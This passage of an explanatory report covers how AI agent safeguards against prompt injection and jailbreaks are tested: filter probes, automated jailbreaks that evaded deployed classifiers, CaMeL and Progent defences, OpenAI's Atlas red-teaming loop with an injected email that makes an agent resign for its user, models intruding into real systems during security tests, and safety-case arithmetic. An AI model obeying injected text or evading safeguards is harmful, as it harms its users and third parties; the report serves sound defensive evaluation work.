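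The team also checked whether its layers make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external filter's than two external filters' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the external filter's stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the scores of two external filters helped only a little. This is good evidence that a probe and a filter make different mistakes on old attacks, but it doesn't show how often both would miss an attack designed to get past both.

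Later attackers did get past the filters. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that this attack evaded the deployed filters on three later Claude models in 92% to 100% of cases, with little loss in the quality of their answers.

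The second result matters because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one older attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Developers can't rely on this loss of capability for protection if some attacks avoid it.

AISI developed its attack over several months, using accounts exempt from bans. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. The May test scored individual exchanges, so it does not show whether that kind of monitoring would have caught the attacker first.

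### CaMeL: planning before reading

A filter can only stop an attack it recognises. Another approach is to limit what the model can do even if it is fooled. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the history of databases, which used to run commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers solved the problem by changing how commands were built rather than by improving detection. They defined the command before inserting the user's text, so the database could no longer treat the text as part of the command.

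CaMeL, a 2025 system whose designers include Edoardo Debenedetti of AgentDojo, does something similar for agents. Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to summarise her two latest emails and send the summary to her colleague Anna.

1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program, which fetches two emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Anna.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these steps. A second model without any tools writes the summary.
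3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. The summary carries a label showing that it comes partly from a stranger.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might, for example, forbid sending anything to an address that came out of a stranger's email.

The stranger can't add a step to a program that the planner wrote before anyone opened his email, however persuasive the email is. He can still distort the content of the summary, and CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this from the attacks the system is meant to prevent. They also showed that information can leak indirectly, for instance when a private value determines whether the program stops with an error that an outsider can observe.

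According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its completion rate depends partly on documentation, because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify the output format, and that the researchers had to add it to get reasonable results. Each set of tools needs this addition only once, but a test that skips it will make the defence appear to lower the completion rate more than it has to.

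But if the office worker says "do what Anna asks in her email", the planner can't work out the steps until the agent has read the email.

### Progent: permission for each action

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with such tasks by letting the rules change as the agent works. A policy lists the tool calls that the agent may make, including their details, and an ordinary program blocks everything else. For the request about Anna's email, it would work roughly like this:

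1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for Anna's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages in the team chat. The model proposes a wider policy that allows reading the inbox and posting to the chat.
3. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. It does, so somebody has to approve it.
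4. The agent learns the user's name in the chat, and the model proposes to allow messages to that name only. This permits nothing new, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the messages contains a stranger's instruction to forward the inbox to him. If the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the solver again detects an expansion and asks for approval.

If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, every automatic change from $P$ to $P'$ satisfies

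$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals. This guarantee depends on the first policy and on whoever approves the expansions, not on the model's judgement.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that utility held up. They measured the 1.0% with a setting that imitates a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy. The guarantee has no effect when nothing refuses an expansion, so the low rate shows only that the benchmark's fixed attacks rarely fooled the model that writes the policies. The rate was 2.5% when updates were switched off and the first policy stayed in force, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

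Combining Progent with a model that itself resists injection gives a rough check on whether the two defences fail independently. Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that worked on undefended GPT-4o. Against undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded, so adding Progent would leave about 0.17% if the layers were independent. The measured rate was 0.5%, three times as high. With Meta SecAlign, the measured rate was 0.3%, compared with 0.12% under independence. On a benchmark of AgentDojo's size, these rates represent only a handful of cases, so chance could explain the gap, but one would also expect a gap in this direction if attacks that fool a strong model also tend to get past the rules.

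### An attacker who knows the rules

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing systems like CaMeL and Progent against an attacker who knows the policy and adapts to it. Few earlier tests had used such an attacker. The attacker may optimise text against the component that checks actions, make outside material appear to come from a trusted source, persuade the user to approve something, or look for indirect leaks. The tester reports the share of harmful actions carried out, the utility compared with an undefended agent, how often the system asks for approval, and the extra computation required.

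They then applied part of the protocol to Progent. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every attack goal in that suite, and ran everything three times. To try to get the policy-writing model to permit the harmful action, their adaptive attack presented it as a necessary step that had already been authorised.

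| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This agrees with the earlier results of Shi and colleagues, whose own adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

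But an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is a warning sign, as it was for image classifiers. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making their text sound harmless to the policy model also made it less compelling to the agent. They never ran the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so nobody can tell how strong it was. The small variation between runs isn't much reassurance, because each run repeated the same cases with the agent's temperature set to zero. Narisetty and colleagues call the result preliminary. It hasn't been peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same approach.

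Progent's drawbacks are clearer than its security gains. With Progent, the agent completed 40% fewer tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. In Workspace, where no attack worked even without a defence, the share of completed tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. Much of the lost utility may come from using a small model to write the policies, since Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and saw little loss. A company that switches to a cheaper policy model should therefore measure utility again.

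### What remains to be tested when a rule is enforced

If the program that checks the rules works correctly and every action goes through it, the first place for an attacker to look for a weakness is the policy itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that having a model update the policies creates a new target for manipulation. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, review the updates. A tester can compare each policy with the smallest set of actions that the task needs, and count the unnecessary and missing permissions. An attack success rate reveals only the unnecessary permissions that the attacks happened to use.

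An attacker can misuse the actions that even a perfect policy allows. For example, an attacker can manipulate an assistant that is allowed to book any hotel in Paris into booking the attacker's hotel, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address this. Tests of such attacks need a goal that the attacker can reach using only permitted calls, and most of AgentDojo's cases lack such a goal.

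Systems that label data can also get the source wrong. They normally treat user input as trusted, but users paste in text from web pages and emails. Narisetty and colleagues note that in one such system, FIDES, data without a label counts as trusted. To test the labels, testers have to send outside text into the system by every route it might take, including the clipboard, stored memory and messages from other agents, and check how the system labels it.

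Finally, many of these systems ask the user when the rules don't settle a question. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. In ordinary use, nearly all of those requests will be harmless, just as nearly all of the email filter's alarms are false, and people who have approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. The human reviewers who brought Progent's attack success rate down to zero were checking policies for a security experiment, so they may have been more careful than ordinary users. A more realistic test would have office workers use the assistant for several weeks while testers slip in a few harmful requests and count how many the workers approve.

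## From test results to a decision about a deployed system

A company that has tested its email assistant still has to decide whether to let its staff use it. The test result shows only how one version of the assistant performed against the attacks that testers knew or could find at the time. After release, the model, its tools and its attackers all change. The company therefore has to decide when to test again and what result would make it withdraw the assistant.

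### Why a result expires

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists as a limit of red teaming that its findings apply to a particular moment, and the risks may change as models develop. OpenAI's current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 with a *system card*, a document that reports a developer's tests of a new model. By 29 September, OpenAI had added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day will probably read far more outside material than a chatbot does. This gives attackers more places to plant malicious text, and a test of Astra as a chatbot doesn't cover those places.

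A company that edits its assistant's instructions should repeat its tests, because a change to the instructions can matter as much as a new tool. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in 18.8% of cases. The same model's rate fell to 8.0% with instructions on when to ask the user for approval. These tests used ambiguous tasks instead of attackers.

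The people attacking a product change over time, even if the product stays the same. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that many more people can look for jailbreaks after release than before. Most may have no harmful plans, but they can post what they find where others will use it.

### How OpenAI updates its Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update from December 2025, which followed the discovery of a new class of injections. The company works in a loop:

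1. An attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns everything the agent thought and did. The attacker model revises its draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version. OpenAI trains this model by reinforcement learning, so it also improves from one attack to the next.
2. An attack succeeds. In OpenAI's example, the attacker model puts an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, resigns on the user's behalf and never writes the reply.
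3. OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that the current version fails to resist. It sent one such retrained version to all Atlas users.
4. Staff adjust the safeguards around the model. A successful attack may have exposed a gap in the monitoring, for instance, or in the safety instructions that the model reads.
5. The attacker model searches again, now against the updated agent. OpenAI can also add techniques that it has seen outsiders use.

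A replay of old attacks can't take the place of the new search in the last step. For Astra, OpenAI reports doing both.

OpenAI's attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's hidden reasoning. It found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports, and the later GPT-Red extends the same approach. This advantage makes OpenAI more likely to find a given flaw first, but an outsider needs only one flaw that OpenAI has missed. The company published no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

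OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to read its requests for confirmation carefully, and to avoid broad instructions, such as to deal with their email however it sees fit. Logging out limits the damage even when an injection works.

### Bug bounties and outside testers

A developer can also pay outsiders to look for flaws. In a *bug bounty*, anyone who meets the entry conditions can earn money by reporting one, as in Anthropic's programme for its Constitutional Classifiers. Alternatively, the developer can hire testers or work with a government institute. These arrangements typically differ as follows:

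| | Bug bounty | Hired testers | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The product, or a test version of it | Whatever versions the developer chooses | Sometimes internal tools and design details |
| Incentive | Money for each accepted flaw | A wage, perhaps with a bonus | A public task, with no payment per flaw |
| Disclosure | A private report to the developer | The developer usually decides | The institute may publish, often after the developer has had time to respond |

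Access affects what testers can find. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and design details and built special test configurations for it. OpenAI then used universal jailbreaks found by UK AISI to measure improvements to its monitoring. A bounty hunter with an ordinary account would have had much less access. UK AISI adds that state-backed testers can draw on national security expertise.

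Bounty hunters are paid only when they succeed, so they have a reason to try hard, but also a reason to leave when the target looks too difficult. A month without reports may mean that the defence is strong or that nobody was trying, so the developer needs to know how many hours people spent. Hired testers keep working, but they may get bored, or hold back if they own shares in the developer and would profit from a release. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, giving them no shares, and dropping those who do much worse than the others.

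Under any of these arrangements, publishing a jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it, but keeping it secret prevents anyone else from checking the developer's claims.

Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Testers therefore need to contain their tests and get consent from anyone whose systems the tests might reach.

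### Turning a result into an argument

A developer can't decide whether to release a system from an attack success rate alone. The developer also needs an argument that connects the rate to real-world harm, which engineers call a *safety case*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. If a model isn't capable of serious harm, its developer can base the safety case on that alone. Otherwise the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

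UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building this argument. The developer:

1. states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming;
2. lists the safeguards, including those that stop harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access at all, and those that keep the others effective over time;
3. gathers evidence from red teaming and other tests, with third parties either running some tests or reviewing the results;
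4. plans when to test again;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

Sharing the written justification lets outsiders criticise it, and UK AISI also encourages developers to publish it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The five steps do not specify how strong the evidence must be. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies this problem and offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, as one solution.

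Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Safeguards make a novice's project take longer, and some novices will give up. The developer uses three stages to estimate how many give up.

Testers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester takes. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the model would say without safeguards. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves their account open so that the search isn't interrupted. It then adds a penalty to their recorded time, based on how long a separate team needs to get round the identity checks.

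The developer then works out how the extra time changes an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a novice can use $Q$ answers a day, so that a project needing $r$ answers takes $r/Q$ days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another $E(r)$ days, then

$$p_{\text{safeguards}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{none}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ days, with safeguards on the left and without them on the right. The novice reaches the same point as before, but later.

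Finally, the developer combines this with an estimate of how long people persist. If $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a success, and $f(t)$ the distribution of time that novices are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ twice, once with the assistant and once without it. The difference, called *uplift*, is the risk that the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold.

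### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, 100 novices a year start trying to write a destructive computer virus. Each needs 30 answers from an AI assistant and can use one a day, so the project takes 30 days if the assistant has no safeguards. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds two days per answer, including delays from bans, which lengthens the project to 30 + 60 = 90 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing serious damage, and the developer will accept an uplift of at most 0.5 successes a year.

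| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Safeguards cost two days per answer | 90 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards cost one day per answer | 60 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The red team's estimate would allow the developer to release the assistant, but if real attackers need only one day per answer, the uplift is nearly three times the limit. The result depends as much on the "novices who persist" column as on the red team's work. Red teaming cannot measure that column, so the developer has to ask experts for it. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model.

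### Whether red teamers resemble attackers

The safety case requires red teamers to be at least as good as real attackers at evading the safeguards, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. They don't have to resemble real attackers in other ways. Clymer and colleagues therefore give them generous conditions. Red teamers can work on the requests in any order, which a novice with a real project can't, and they can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, the internet and jailbreaks bought on black markets.

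Red teamers are usually more skilled than the average novice, but a novice can use a universal jailbreak that an expert has posted. The red team therefore needs to match the best attacker whose work becomes public, which is much harder than outperforming a novice.

Averages can hide this problem. Suppose one in ten attackers in the example gets a working jailbreak immediately, while the rest need slightly more than two days per answer, so the average is still two. The fast tenth alone would cause 0.4 successes a year, because their projects take only 30 days. The others would cause about another 0.4, bringing the total to roughly 0.8 and the uplift to 0.7, which exceeds the limit. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by keeping a separate curve for each red teamer and treating $E(r)$ as a range of possible values instead of one average.

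The searches must also continue after release. In the safety case, a bug bounty can provide part of this testing, and the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them.

### Whether fixes arrive in time

The hypothetical developer retrains its filters and model every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is set to exceed the threshold, the developer gives itself a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all safeguards useless. In the simulation, risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to finish their projects.

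A month's delay would be riskier in the virus example. A novice who starts on the day the jailbreak appears can finish in 30 days, just as the month ends. Someone who already has 20 of the 30 answers needs only ten more days. The acceptable delay therefore depends on how quickly attackers can do harm and how many are already partway through.

The developer also has to be able to fix the flaw. A paper from May reports that the automated attack UK AISI published in February 2026 still beat Anthropic's filters on later Claude models. The tests may have ended well before May, but they are a reason to doubt that a month is always enough time for a fix. If no fix works, the developer can still protect the public by restricting access, but only if it is willing to disappoint its customers.

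Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests. The stranger who emails the office worker is such an attacker. He needs only one successful email, the assistant acts on it within seconds, and a fix the next morning won't bring back the data. His attempts also take him little effort, so delay won't discourage him the way it discourages a novice with a three-month project. For the email assistant, it makes more sense to base the safety case on the worst the assistant can do than on how long an attack takes to write.

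### What system cards report

Developers now publish attack results in some detail. The clearest reports give separate results for each product, number of attempts and set of safeguards, because each of these can change the result substantially. VentureBeat cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

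The rate without safeguards would have been close to 100% if the scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

Later cards also give results for a stated number of attempts. For Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates on a benchmark of indirect injections. OpenAI reports results for Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark made of 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions. Both developers include GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison:

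| Model | Developer reporting the result | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

The two results for Sol differ by seven percentage points, so the developers' tests can't have been identical, and Opus 5's 2.0% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. Each developer's comparison with Sol is more informative, although OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI's comparison also uses a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to Astra could succeed more often.

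OpenAI did run its own adaptive jailbreak tests, in which attackers responded to Astra's answers over several turns. The card shows results for different numbers of attempts. The attackers were unlike those used in training, and the tests covered the model without the filters around the product. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The filters and later detection have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

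In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for Sol. Even at that rate, the colleague who can try 500 emails would have about a 65% chance of at least one success if his attempts were independent.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that in the agent tests, which Anthropic ran without the additional safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. It has temporarily made its filters more cautious while it works to reduce false alarms, so some legitimate users will trigger them.

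Press reports can make such results sound more final than they are. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of the scenarios users will face, an equally strong attack could still succeed in up to 2.3% of all such scenarios.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anyone with an account can attack the finished product within the provider's rules, but they can't repeat tests that use private attacks or a version without production safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Their involvement is reassuring to the extent that they can choose their tests and publish what they find.

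There is also no agreed standard for judging whether safeguards are good enough, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes. This report from the research organisation GovAI recommends shared benchmarks, published false positive rates, and a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. Separate assessments matter because the same model may have strong filters in one product and weaker ones in another.

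System cards mostly contain evidence and often lack the argument connecting it to a decision. When companies began to rely on safeguards against biological misuse, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged the evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic to be decent but incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment (the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims) consists of eight numbered claims with supporting evidence and a list of limitations. Developers could present their case for misuse safeguards in the same way, so that critics could identify which claim they dispute.

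### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial tests in order to find and reduce systemic risks. These tests are part of a broader duty to evaluate the models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against security breaches.

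The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. METR offers developers a sample framework that covers these reports, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

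Neither Article 55 nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. Two developers could both comply even if one put much more effort into testing than the other. The AI Office can ask them to justify the difference, but customers may never see the full reports.
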